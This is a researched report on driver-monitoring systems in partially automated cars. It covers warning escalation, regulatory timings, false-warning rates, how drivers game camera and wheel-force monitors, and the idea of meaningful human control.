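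A Tesla driver who texts while the monitor tolerates it behaves like someone on call, but the car is not responsible for detecting every hazard and requesting help in time. Tesla may eventually close that gap by changing the car instead of the monitor. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year.

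Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026) describes how GM is studying drivers' responses in a simulator that records their eye movements, heart stress and sweating. These measurements could help GM decide how much warning drivers need, even if the cars it sells monitor drivers with only a camera.

If a car offers both eyes-off driving and Super Cruise, GM's existing Level 2 system, its monitor will have to switch between requiring readiness and requiring attention during a trip. A driver who has legitimately been reading for an hour will then have to stop, and the habit may be hard to break.

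### Asking the driver

Cars that can hold a conversation could check readiness by asking the driver. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of research on cars that converse and reason about goals, considers a Level 3 car approaching unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready."

The glance could mean that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they did what the car asked. The reply could express readiness, politeness or confidence in the car. A look at the blocked lane before the question would have been evidence that the driver had noticed it unprompted. A look afterward is much weaker evidence, because the question has changed the behavior the monitor is trying to measure. The Volvo reminders similarly brought drivers' eyes back to the road without ensuring that the drivers understood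 they had to act.

A question with a checkable answer would be more informative. The car could ask which lane is open, for example, and compare the answer with its own map of the roadworks. But answering takes time and attention. If the driver has 5.5 seconds to take over, a four-second exchange leaves only 1.5. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the car's decision enough to outweigh the burden of the exchange. That probably limits questions to events identified well in advance. The car must also be able to keep driving safely if the driver says nothing or answers unclearly.

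Conversation could also affect trust. Feng suggests that a car that gives good route advice may also seem better at driving, though nobody has established this. Given how the high-trust drivers did on the Volvo track, the idea would be worth testing before carmakers add a talking assistant to a Level 2 car.

So far there is little evidence that asking drivers questions improves takeovers. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the effect of conversation on takeovers remains unresolved. Data from ordinary driving could also be misleading, because if cars tend to ask questions in easy situations, the takeovers that follow will look good whether or not the questions helped. Feng recommends randomized comparisons in simulators, and records that include the occasions when the car asked nothing.

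The table sets out which measure suits each role, including the short period when a driver on call is taking over.

| Role | What the monitor should require | What it can permit | What it still can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Attention, and being awake and sober | Mirror checks and other brief glances | Whether the driver understood what they saw |
| Supervising (Level 2) | Attention, and being awake, sober and able to act | Brief glances; hands off the wheel in some modes | Whether the driver expects the car to deal with the hazard |
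| On call (Level 3) | Readiness within the car's time budget | Reading or watching a film | Whether the driver would understand the scene in time |
| Taking over after a request | Attention to the road, free hands and signs of understanding | Only what doesn't delay the takeover | Whether "I'm ready" is true |
| Passenger (Level 4, within its limits) | Neither attention nor readiness | Sleep | Not applicable |

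## Warnings, lockouts and automatic stops

When a monitor classifies a driver as inattentive, the car warns the driver, checks for a change, and then either clears the warning or gives a stronger one. If no warning works, the car slows and perhaps stops, and it may lock the driver out of the automation afterward. The same escalation has to serve drivers who are reading a message, asleep or having a stroke, and the car may not be able to distinguish between them.

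### The choice at each step

The carmaker first has to choose whether drivers will see, hear or feel the warning. A symbol on the instrument panel annoys people least, but a driver looking at a phone won't see it. A sound, or a vibration in the seat or wheel, reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and the vibration doesn't disturb the passengers.

BlueCruise uses gaze data to choose the type of alert. According to NTSB, a driver who is looking at the instrument panel when the 5 seconds run out gets only a visual alert there. A driver looking anywhere else off the road also gets a chime. If the visual alert has no effect, the chime follows 3 seconds later. Using only a visual alert at first is reasonable if the driver notices it, but people can stare at a display without taking it in. NTSB wants Ford to engage more than one sense from the first alert.

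The car must then check whether the driver has complied. A brief look at the road is normally enough for Ford's timer, although a driver who has been looking at the floor has to look up for longer. A stricter design requires more at each stage. The first warning might clear when the driver looks up, and the last only when the driver takes the wheel, which is harder to do absent-mindedly.

A warning can prompt an action but fail to sustain attention. Some minutes before the San Antonio crash, the driver twice received a warning to put his hands on the wheel as the car left hands-free mode. Both times, the car detected his hands within 2 seconds. The later alerts were to watch the road, which takes sustained attention rather than one quick movement.

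Slowing the car is both a warning and a safety measure. Some cars pulse the brakes or tug the seat belt to get the driver's attention before slowing significantly. Braking also affects the traffic behind, so hard braking requires stronger evidence than a chime does.

A lockout comes last because it gives the driver a reason to respond earlier next time. But if the car stopped steering as soon as it imposed the lockout, it would hand control to a person who had just failed to respond. A drowsy driver who continues after a lockout also has to steer by hand, so a lockout works better with advice to stop and rest.

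### Three sequences compared

UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts the negotiation of international vehicle rules, sets minimum requirements for Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which calls them driver control assistance systems. In the United States, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) has no legal force but gives carmakers a grade to aim for.

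The table gives the time in seconds after the driver looks away, assuming they don't look back. The UN column shows the latest times allowed by the original 2024 text, and the IIHS column shows the limits for a "good" grade.

| Step | Ford BlueCruise, hands-free | UN Regulation 171, original text | IIHS, "good" grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s: sight, usually with sound | 5 s: sight, usually with sound or touch | 10 s: any two senses |
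| Stronger warning | 8 s: sound added, if the first was visual only | 8 s: more intense, always with sound or touch | 20 s: a third sense, or slowing begins |
| Last warning | Continuous sound plus touch; NTSB gives no time | 13 s: an instruction to take control immediately | No separate step |
| Automatic slowing begins | After the last warning; NTSB gives no time | 18 s | 35 s |
| Final speed | 10 km/h, or a full stop | Full stop | 16 km/h or less |
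| Look that resets the clock | Normally 0.2 s | At least 0.2 s, and longer if the situation requires it | Not tested |
| Lockout | NTSB describes none | Required at least after a second automatic response, until the car is restarted | For the rest of the drive, once the driver has taken over |

Ford's first two alerts come as late as the UN text allows, and its reset rule matches the UN minimum. The UN text also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer or by warning again at once, but the Mach-E's monitor did neither in San Antonio.

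The time differences between the columns amount to long distances at highway speed. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,850 feet in 18 seconds and about 3,600 feet in 35. IIHS probably set generous limits because it had to distinguish among cars already on sale, some of which responded very late or not at all.

The UN rules have changed since 2024. A first series of amendments took effect on 26 September 2025 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025, Spanish edition). The proposal for it would let cars start maneuvers themselves and skip the requests to put hands on the wheel (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). A UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Cars approved under the later versions may therefore have to meet different times from those in the table.

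### Drivers who are asleep or ill

Waiting between warnings gives a distracted driver a chance to respond, but it only delays help for an unconscious one. If a driver collapses at 70 mph and the car waits the full 18 seconds before braking gently, at 3 meters per second squared, it travels nearly half a mile before it stops. Nobody is watching for hazards during the first 18 seconds.

Sleep falls between the two cases, because a sound or vibration may wake the driver. As with any takeover, the driver then needs time to become ready, and a startled driver may steer badly. If the system stops escalating as soon as the driver's eyes open, it could hand control back to someone who falls asleep again a minute later.

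A car can shorten the sequence if it detects the driver's condition. The UN text lets carmakers start at any stage or skip stages, so a car that detects closed eyes and a slumped head could go straight to the strongest warning. The text also requires some way to check for disengagement, such as drowsiness detection, when a driver has given no input for a long time. The Mach-E's monitor detects only distraction, so a driver who fell asleep would get help only if the camera registered the closed eyes or drooping head as looking away.

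An ill driver also needs someone to call an ambulance. IIHS lists three emergency measures: the slowdown, the lockout and an automatic emergency call. The Mach-E could call 911 after a crash, but the feature was off by default, and the owner had to turn it on and pair a phone. The San Antonio car made no call, though NTSB couldn't establish whether the owner had enabled the feature.

### What the IIHS ratings found

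None of the 14 systems that IIHS has rated earned a "good" grade overall. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* announced the results in March 2024. The table shows how many systems received each grade, overall and in the three categories most relevant to escalation, based on the list on IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* page.

| Grade | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
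|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Poor | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The only system rated acceptable was Teammate, on the Lexus LS. A GMC Sierra with General Motors' Super Cruise was the only car with a good grade for emergency procedures, but it got a poor grade for driver monitoring. Its procedures for an unresponsive driver depend on the monitor detecting the driver's condition.

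An overall grade of poor doesn't always mean poor warnings. BlueCruise was among the 11 systems rated poor, even though it shared the highest grade for monitoring and got a grade of good for reminders. IIHS adds up demerits across seven categories, and any total above 49 is poor. BlueCruise's grades come to 73 demerits, 50 of them for "safety features", which covers things like whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

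A good grade for reminders also doesn't mean that the warnings work on real drivers. In the IIHS test, the driver looks down at the steering wheel while holding a foam block the size of a phone, and keeps looking down until the test ends. This measures how a car responds to someone who never looks up. The San Antonio driver kept looking up briefly, a pattern the test doesn't cover.

The ratings are also weak evidence about what carmakers sell now, because they cover cars from model years 2021 to 2024 and Tesla software from 2023.

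### Why so many warnings are false

Even an accurate monitor can give many false warnings, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. In a hypothetical long drive divided into 10,000 short stretches, the driver is disengaged in 5% of them. The monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- The driver is disengaged in 500 stretches, and the monitor correctly warns in 450.
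- The driver is attentive in 9,500 stretches, and the monitor wrongly warns in 475.

Of the 925 warnings, 51% are false. In general, if p is the share of time the driver is disengaged, d the share of disengagement the monitor catches and f the share of attentive time it wrongly flags, then

share of warnings that are false = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + pd].

Catching more disengagement would barely reduce the proportion of false warnings, which would still be 49% if the monitor caught every case. Cutting the wrongly flagged share from 5% to 1% would lower that proportion to 17%.

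The most careful drivers get the highest share of false warnings. With the same monitor, 85% of warnings are false for a driver who is disengaged 1% of the time, compared with 11% for a driver who is disengaged 30% of the time. The drivers who need the monitor least therefore have the best reason to think it is useless, and their complaints accurately describe their own experience.

A carmaker can reduce false warnings by having the system wait longer before it warns the driver. The next table uses invented detection rates to show the drawback, again assuming 500 disengaged stretches in 10,000.

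| Threshold | Disengagement caught | Attentive time wrongly flagged | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false | Disengaged stretches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 5% | 475 | 51% | 50 |
| Medium | 75% | 3% | 285 | 43% | 125 |
| Long | 50% | 1% | 95 | 28% | 250 |

The long threshold produces four-fifths fewer false warnings than the short one but misses five times as much disengagement. It also delays every correct warning, which the table doesn't show. At 70 mph, a car travels about 100 feet during each second of delay.

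Escalation is a better solution, because the driver's reaction to a mild warning is new evidence of whether the monitor was right. Suppose that 99% of wrongly flagged drivers and 80% of rightly flagged ones respond as the monitor requires within 3 seconds. With the short threshold, about 5 false cases and 90 true ones remain, so only about 5% of the stronger warnings are false. A car can therefore give a gentle first warning early and save harsher ones for drivers who don't react.

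Escalating warnings work only if the monitor's later readings of the driver can correct an earlier mistake. If dark sunglasses make the camera misread an attentive driver's gaze, looking at the road won't clear the warning, and the car may escalate to braking. The driver needs another way to respond, such as gripping the wheel. The monitor also needs to distinguish between a driver who is looking away and one whose eyes the camera can't detect.

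### Annoyance and the off switch

Safety bodies take driver annoyance into account. Euro NCAP can withhold points from a feature that drivers won't accept, and the UN regulation lets drivers permanently turn off the sound or vibration that the car must give when the speed limit changes.

There is less hard evidence on how drivers respond to nuisance warnings from distraction monitors. The EU mandate has covered all new cars for only five months, too short a time to learn how many owners switch the warning off or whether those owners crash more often. Early objections from privacy advocates were about the cabin camera. Tesla made its monitor less sensitive in 2025, which suggests that customers were complaining but doesn't show that the warnings were false.

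The harm an off switch does depends on what it turns off. Under the UN rules, Level 2 assistance can't start unless the car can monitor the driver, so a driver who wants to avoid the warnings must also give up the automation. That may not make driving much more dangerous, given the lack of evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, unless the driver keeps texting while steering by hand.

Losing automatic emergency braking is much worse, because it is associated with fewer front-to-rear crashes. Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking during a trip and keep using BlueCruise, although the braking system came back on at the next start. The NTSB recommended that Ford require it whenever BlueCruise is running, because the driver may be less attentive then.

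If the automation switches off every time the driver nudges the wheel, for example to give a cyclist more room, drivers may learn not to make these useful adjustments. IIHS therefore gives credit to systems that let the driver and car share the steering. Eleven of the 14 systems got a good grade for this, while Super Cruise and both Tesla systems got a poor one.

### Stopping in a live lane

An automatic stop can leave an unresponsive driver stationary in a highway lane, like the people killed in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

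The danger depends on how long the car stays there and how many vehicles come up behind it. The eastbound side of the highway in San Antonio carries about 52,000 vehicles a day in three lanes. If they were spread evenly, one would pass in each lane every 5 seconds. The first police officers arrived about seven minutes after that crash, enough time for roughly 85 vehicles to approach a car stopped in one lane. Fewer would come at night, but their drivers would have more trouble seeing the car.

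Some of those vehicles may also be running partial automation. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores a stationary vehicle only if its sensors never detected that vehicle moving. A BlueCruise car that follows the stopping car until it stops can therefore respond to it, but one that arrives a minute later can't. This might be an argument for crawling instead of stopping. BlueCruise slows to 10 km/h when the lane lines are visible and no vehicle is ahead, and stops completely when it can't detect the lines. A crawling car may be easier for other cars' radar to detect, and it could get past a blind bend. But it differs in speed from the surrounding traffic almost as much as a stopped car does, and it is still moving with nobody in charge.

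Stopping in the lane is dangerous, but so is driving on at 70 mph with an unconscious driver, and the two risks should be compared. A stop in the lane is easiest to defend in a slow queue, where following drivers are close and already braking, and hardest just past a crest on a fast road at night. In situations between these extremes, the car can reduce the risk by slowing gradually, switching on its hazard lights early and calling for help before it has stopped.

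Leaving the lane is better still, if the car can do it safely. The UN text requires this only of cars that can already propose or start lane changes. On a highway, such a car must be designed to move toward a slower lane or an emergency lane when traffic and the road allow. Other cars may stop in their lane. There also has to be room to stop outside the lane. In San Antonio, the highway had a 10-foot shoulder on the right and a 12-foot one on the left, so a car in the center lane had only one lane to cross. The Philadelphia work zone had narrowed lanes and limited shoulders.

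Moving across traffic to reach the shoulder requires sensors that cover the sides and rear, and a mistake could kill someone in the next lane. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, describes rules that let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. A car that can overtake by itself is better equipped to reach the shoulder when its driver collapses, but it also gives a healthy driver less to do and may tempt them to stop supervising. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative at the UN working party that discussed the changes welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that the extensions might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

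Current tests don't establish how well these measures work. IIHS ends its trial once the car has slowed by 10 mph and doesn't grade where the car stops. It relies on the carmaker to confirm the emergency call and the lockout. The UN regulation requires carmakers to report at least once a year how many times their cars have responded to an unavailable driver. The reports would be more useful if they also included where each car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether anything hit it.

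## How drivers satisfy a monitor without paying attention

A driver who keeps meeting the monitor's criteria never gets a warning, a lockout or an automatic stop, whatever else they are doing. Drivers game the monitor in three ways.

- Defeating the sensor means blocking it or giving it a false signal. The driver may obstruct the camera, hide their eyes from it, or let an object do the work of a hand on the wheel.
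- Hiding an activity leaves the sensor working but puts the activity where the sensor can't distinguish it from driving. The Mach-E's monitor made this possible by classifying a look at a phone held above the wheel as a look at the road.
- Learning the least behavior means giving the monitor the input it asks for, but as briefly and as seldom as it will accept.

Drivers sometimes fool a monitor without meaning to. A driver who wears dark sunglasses because the sun is low may hide their eyes from the camera as completely as one who wears them to sleep undetected. People may hold a phone high because that makes it easier to glance at the road. The San Antonio driver kept resetting Ford's timer by looking up briefly, but may not have known the timer existed.

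### Why a rewarded proxy drifts

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Force on the steering wheel is a fair sign of a driver's involvement as long as drivers produce it only by steering. Once a car warns drivers whenever the force is missing, they also have a reason to produce it just to stop the warning. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said such a system can teach drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

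Some invented numbers show how the proxy loses its value. Suppose drivers are supervising properly 80% of the time. At first, they pass a wheel-force check 95% of the time when they are supervising and 20% of the time when they aren't. The share of passed checks that come from supervising drivers is then

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 95%.

After a month, drivers have learned to pass the check 95% of the time even when they aren't supervising. The share of passes that come from supervising drivers falls to 80%, which is what a carmaker would have assumed without the check. Meanwhile, the overall pass rate has risen from 80% to 95%, so a carmaker that judged its monitor by that rate would conclude that supervision had improved, although it hadn't changed.

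### Fourteen new Autopilot users

A second study by IIHS and MIT observed this kind of learning as it happened. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car had Autopilot, a Level 2 system that at the time monitored attention only through a torque sensor in the steering wheel.

When the sensor detected too little force for a short time, the car showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. A small movement of the wheel or of certain other controls cleared this first reminder. If the driver did not respond, the car gave a series of stronger visual and audible alerts, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

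The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded to the first reminder in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Fewer than 2% of the warnings (72) escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore fell by about 71%.

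Drivers answered warnings sooner and let fewer of them escalate, which may mean they became more compliant. It may also mean they learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how little they had to do to stop the warnings.

| Measure | If drivers were supervising better | If drivers had learned the timing | What IIHS found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminders per mile | Fewer | As many or more | 26% more |
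| Escalations | Fewer | Fewer | 64% fewer |
| Length of a first reminder | Shorter | Shorter | About half a second shorter after week one |
| Looking away, hands off and other activities around a reminder | Less | As much or more | More |
| Time until hands came off the wheel again | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |

The fall in escalations is consistent with both explanations, but the other findings point to timing. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attentive driving.

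The evidence for timing isn't conclusive. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so some of the extra reminders could have gone to relaxed but attentive drivers with a light grip. The researchers also measured disengagement only during the alerts and for 10 seconds on either side. At 65 mph and one reminder every three miles, those periods make up roughly an eighth of the drive, and drivers may have behaved differently the rest of the time. With 14 people and 72 escalations, one or two drivers could have produced much of the change.

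Even if the drivers learned the timing, the effect on safety is uncertain. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, and the reminders may have interrupted some of them. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

The study tested a wheel-force monitor in a 2020 car, so its percentages don't apply to the camera monitors that have replaced such systems. Drivers could still learn in the same way from any monitor that gives them prompt, consistent feedback about what it accepts.

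### Cameras against wheel force in 2022

The American Automobile Association (AAA) road test *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) shows that cameras improved monitoring, but that a determined driver could still evade it to some extent. It compared two cars with driver-facing cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, with two that monitored drivers through the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. The Tesla had a cabin camera but didn't use it for monitoring. The cars were 2020 and 2021 models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

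Four AAA researchers took turns driving each car at 63 mph on a California toll road, by day and by night. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and another vehicle drove ahead as a shield. The driver kept their hands off the wheel, facing the road but looking down at the bottom of the wheel in one ten-minute segment, and turning their head toward the center console in another. After each alert, they looked at the road and held the wheel for about five seconds, then looked away and let go again.

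The camera systems alerted the driver after an average of 5 to 8 seconds of looking away, while the wheel systems took about 50 seconds longer. AAA also calculated that drivers using the camera systems were engaged about five times as much of the time. That figure depends on the test script, because the researchers always looked back at the road for five seconds and real drivers might not.

In a final segment, the researchers tried to prevent all alerts using only movements of their eyes, head and hands. The wheel systems then allowed well over 5 minutes of simulated disengagement between alerts, and the camera systems allowed over 2 minutes. At 65 mph, a car travels about two miles in 2 minutes.

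Deliberate evasion therefore stretched the interval roughly sixfold for the wheel systems and perhaps twentyfold for the cameras. The cameras were still better, and the researchers found that evading them took more effort, which could put off a driver who only wants to relax. But the cameras' good results against a driver who follows a script were a poor guide to how they would perform against one who adapts. The researchers seem to have adapted, since in three of the four cars they went longer without an alert at night, after practicing by day. AAA attributes this to practice because darkness had made no notable difference in the scripted segments.

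### Asleep under Full Self-Driving

Tesla has since made the cabin camera its main monitor, starting in 2024 with version 12.4 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Electrek. Reports of gaming have changed accordingly, and those from 2026 mostly concern the camera.

Some Tesla drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the monitoring camera by obstructing it or wearing sunglasses. NBC had identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). This press release came from the office of US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, who wrote to the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about the investigation in September 2026. A Russian news report, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth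 Sahara, 2026), describes the videos as showing drivers who were asleep or otherwise distracted. It adds that NBC found 13 cases in which California drivers were fined. One California owner who admitted to sleeping while FSD drove explained that the system had improved.

Other owners film themselves doing other tasks with their eyes open. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of one driver playing a video game with a controller for a whole trip and another typing on a laptop in a reclined seat. The first driver boasted of beating the eye-tracking camera. Posting such clips attracts an audience, which gives people a reason besides boredom to game the monitor.

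Police have found sleeping drivers too. B.C. RCMP's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026) describes an officer in British Columbia who left a priority call during the morning rush hour on August 27 after passing a Tesla whose driver had his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Ottawa police stopped a Model Y driver in the same condition in November, and that the driver faced a penalty of 490 Canadian dollars.

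The videos are good evidence that a Tesla can keep driving, at least for a while, with a driver who isn't supervising. They can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed and the people who post clips are not typical owners. A clip may also mislead viewers about what happened. Carscoops could not tell whether a Model X whose driver appeared to nod off was running FSD or Autopilot. InsideEVs reports that a woman whom viewers took to be asleep replied that her eyes were open in the video.

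A driver may fall asleep by accident, without trying to fool the monitor, and the monitor may fail to detect it. Electrek's account of a British Columbia case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell this apart from gaming. The driver was wearing large sunglasses. According to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring "will not be activated" when sunglasses or a hat cover the eyes, when something covers the camera, or when the light is poor. The car then checks for force on the steering wheel instead, a kind of check that the 14 Autopilot users had learned to satisfy within a month.

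Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitor with the camera obstructed or the driver's eyes hidden, and what findings would lead it to declare a safety defect. He also objected to a message that Teslas reportedly began showing in 2025, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which encourages a driver the car has just classified as sleepy to supervise FSD. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that the car should pull over and require hands on the wheel instead.

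NHTSA raised a similar concern in a letter to Tesla about partial automation features and drivers "presumed to be drowsy". It asked how Tesla reconciled such a function with its manuals, which require drivers to stay attentive at all times. It also warned that promoting FSD to drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers could increase risk on the roads.

Krishnamoorthi asked for a written reply by September 30. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on September 10 that Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply appears to have become public since. NHTSA's current engineering analysis of FSD, which covers about 3.2 million cars, won't necessarily address his concerns, because it examines whether the software detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time, rather than whether it detects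 that the driver's eyes are closed.

The agency concluded in an earlier analysis that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to strengthen its checks on driver attention.

### What each countermeasure can do

The ratings in this table are reasoned estimates, based on how each countermeasure works.

| Countermeasure | Against defeating the sensor | Against hiding an activity | Against learning the least behavior |
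|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sensors | Strong, if the driver must satisfy all of them | Strong, if one has a view of the hands | Modest |
| Refusing to run without a view of the eyes | Strong | None | None |
| Accumulated measures | None | None | Strong |
| Unpredictable checks | Modest | Modest | Weak if only the timing varies, stronger if the task does |
| Lockouts | Only once the monitor detects it | Only once the monitor detects it | Weak, and possibly harmful |
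| Removing the motive | Modest | Modest | Modest, but little help with mind-wandering |

Whether combining sensors helps depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose a disengaged driver satisfies a camera 20% of the time and a wheel sensor 60% of the time, while an attentive driver satisfies them 95% and 80% of the time. The next table treats the two sensors' errors as independent.

| Rule | Disengaged driver passes | Attentive driver passes |
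|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 95% |
| Both sensors | 12% | 76% |
| Either sensor | 68% | 99% |

A car that falls back on wheel force whenever the camera can't find the eyes comes close to the "either" rule, because a driver can choose which check to take. Requiring both checks removes that choice, but it fails attentive drivers nearly five times as often as the camera alone. A touch sensor would fail fewer of them because it accepts a light grip, which the torque sensor in the Autopilot study often missed. A second camera aimed at the hands would help against hidden phones, but it would add some hardware expense and reduce privacy. Drivers would probably adapt by finding one posture that satisfies every sensor, such as resting a hand on the wheel and facing the road while thinking about something else.

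The most direct answer to a blocked camera is for the automation to refuse to run without a view of the driver's eyes. The car can check for this before the automation starts, when refusing is safe because the driver is still steering. If the view disappears during a trip, the car has to keep steering while it escalates. Refusal also affects people who have an innocent reason for hiding their eyes. Low sun can interfere with the camera too. In the camera-equipped cars AAA tested, it modestly delayed alerts when the driver's head stayed up and only the eyes moved. A determined driver could also stop blocking the camera and show it something false. The monitor would then need to check for signs of a live person, such as natural blinks and small head movements that match the motion of the car.

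Measures that add up inattention over time target the driver who always responds just in time. Autopilot treated each first reminder as finished once the driver nudged the wheel, so thousands of reminders had no further consequence. At 65 mph, the drivers in the study would have received about 21 an hour. A rule that escalated after, for example, the third reminder in ten minutes would have caught this pattern quickly. It would also have escalated for attentive drivers with a light grip, who may have received a large share of the reminders. Errors add up along with correct readings, so this approach suits gaze better than wheel force, which is a poor proxy for attention. Drivers can also learn to stay just under the new limit. If the limit is 10 seconds away from the road in any 30, they can still look away for 9, or 30% of the time. That is an improvement on reading a message in four-second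 glances, and a carmaker can lower the limit further if doing so doesn't cause too many false warnings.

AAA's results suggest that varying the timing of alerts isn't enough to stop drivers from satisfying a monitor without paying attention. The Hyundai's alerts came anywhere from under 20 seconds to about 2 minutes after the driver let go of the wheel, while the Tesla's came after 37 to 39 seconds almost every time. Yet the researchers went more than 5 minutes between alerts in both cars. A driver who acts at intervals shorter than the shortest delay passes every check, even if the timing is random.

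Varying what the driver has to do is more promising. Suppose a car asks six questions an hour that only someone who has been watching the road can answer. A driver who is disengaged 30% of the time then has a 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% chance of failing at least one of them within the hour. A few checks are therefore enough if each one is valid, but valid checks are hard to design because a driver may look up only after hearing the question. Drivers would probably also learn the common questions, or learn to answer most of them with one quick look.

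A lockout increases the penalty for getting caught without making detection more likely. If gaming cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 5%, the penalty has to be ten times as harsh to deter the driver equally. Losing the system for the rest of a trip evidently did little to deter the one driver in the Autopilot study who had 12 lockouts. Other drivers may have learned to answer the first reminder so promptly because of the threat of a lockout. A longer lockout that carries over to later trips would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also give drivers more reason to defeat the sensor outright and penalize them more for each false detection. Lockouts make most sense for clear violations, such as covering the camera, and least sense for a count of missed nudges.

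The remaining approach is to give drivers less reason to game the monitor. A car could prompt the driver to take a break after a long spell of supervision, or to steer for a while before boredom sets in. Its maker could stop recommending the automation to drowsy drivers and stop telling drivers that they can text. These changes would make the automation somewhat less convenient and probably reduce sales, which may be why carmakers have been slow to make them. They would do little to deter people who game the monitor for an audience.

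A more complete solution is an eyes-off car, whose driver can read without hiding it from the monitor. This requires much better sensors and a maker willing to take responsibility for the car's failures. Some drivers would still go beyond what the car allows, by sleeping when it permits only reading or by continuing to read after it has returned to Level 2. Improving a Level 2 car without making it eyes-off can increase the motive to evade the monitor, as with the California owner who slept because the system had become better.

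## Meaningful human control and responsibility

A driver who satisfies the monitor without paying attention is still in control of the car for most legal purposes. Philosophers who study automation have argued for a stricter idea of control, which depends on how the car and driver together would respond to a hazard and on what the people behind the system understand. By that standard, a driver can be legally responsible even when nobody meaningfully controls the car.

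### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes critics' worries that a robot might be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime. Some critics thought it wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however well it worked. Campaign groups such as Article 36 called for people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. Many governments agreed, but nobody had a detailed account of what would count as meaningful control.

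Having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the case of an operator whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The new Autopilot users in the IIHS study came close to this, nudging the wheel about three seconds after a blue light flashed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to say what else control requires. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a person in the street, yet be unable to do it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive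 at two necessary conditions for control.

- Tracking: the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the outcome.
- Tracing: the system's actions must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

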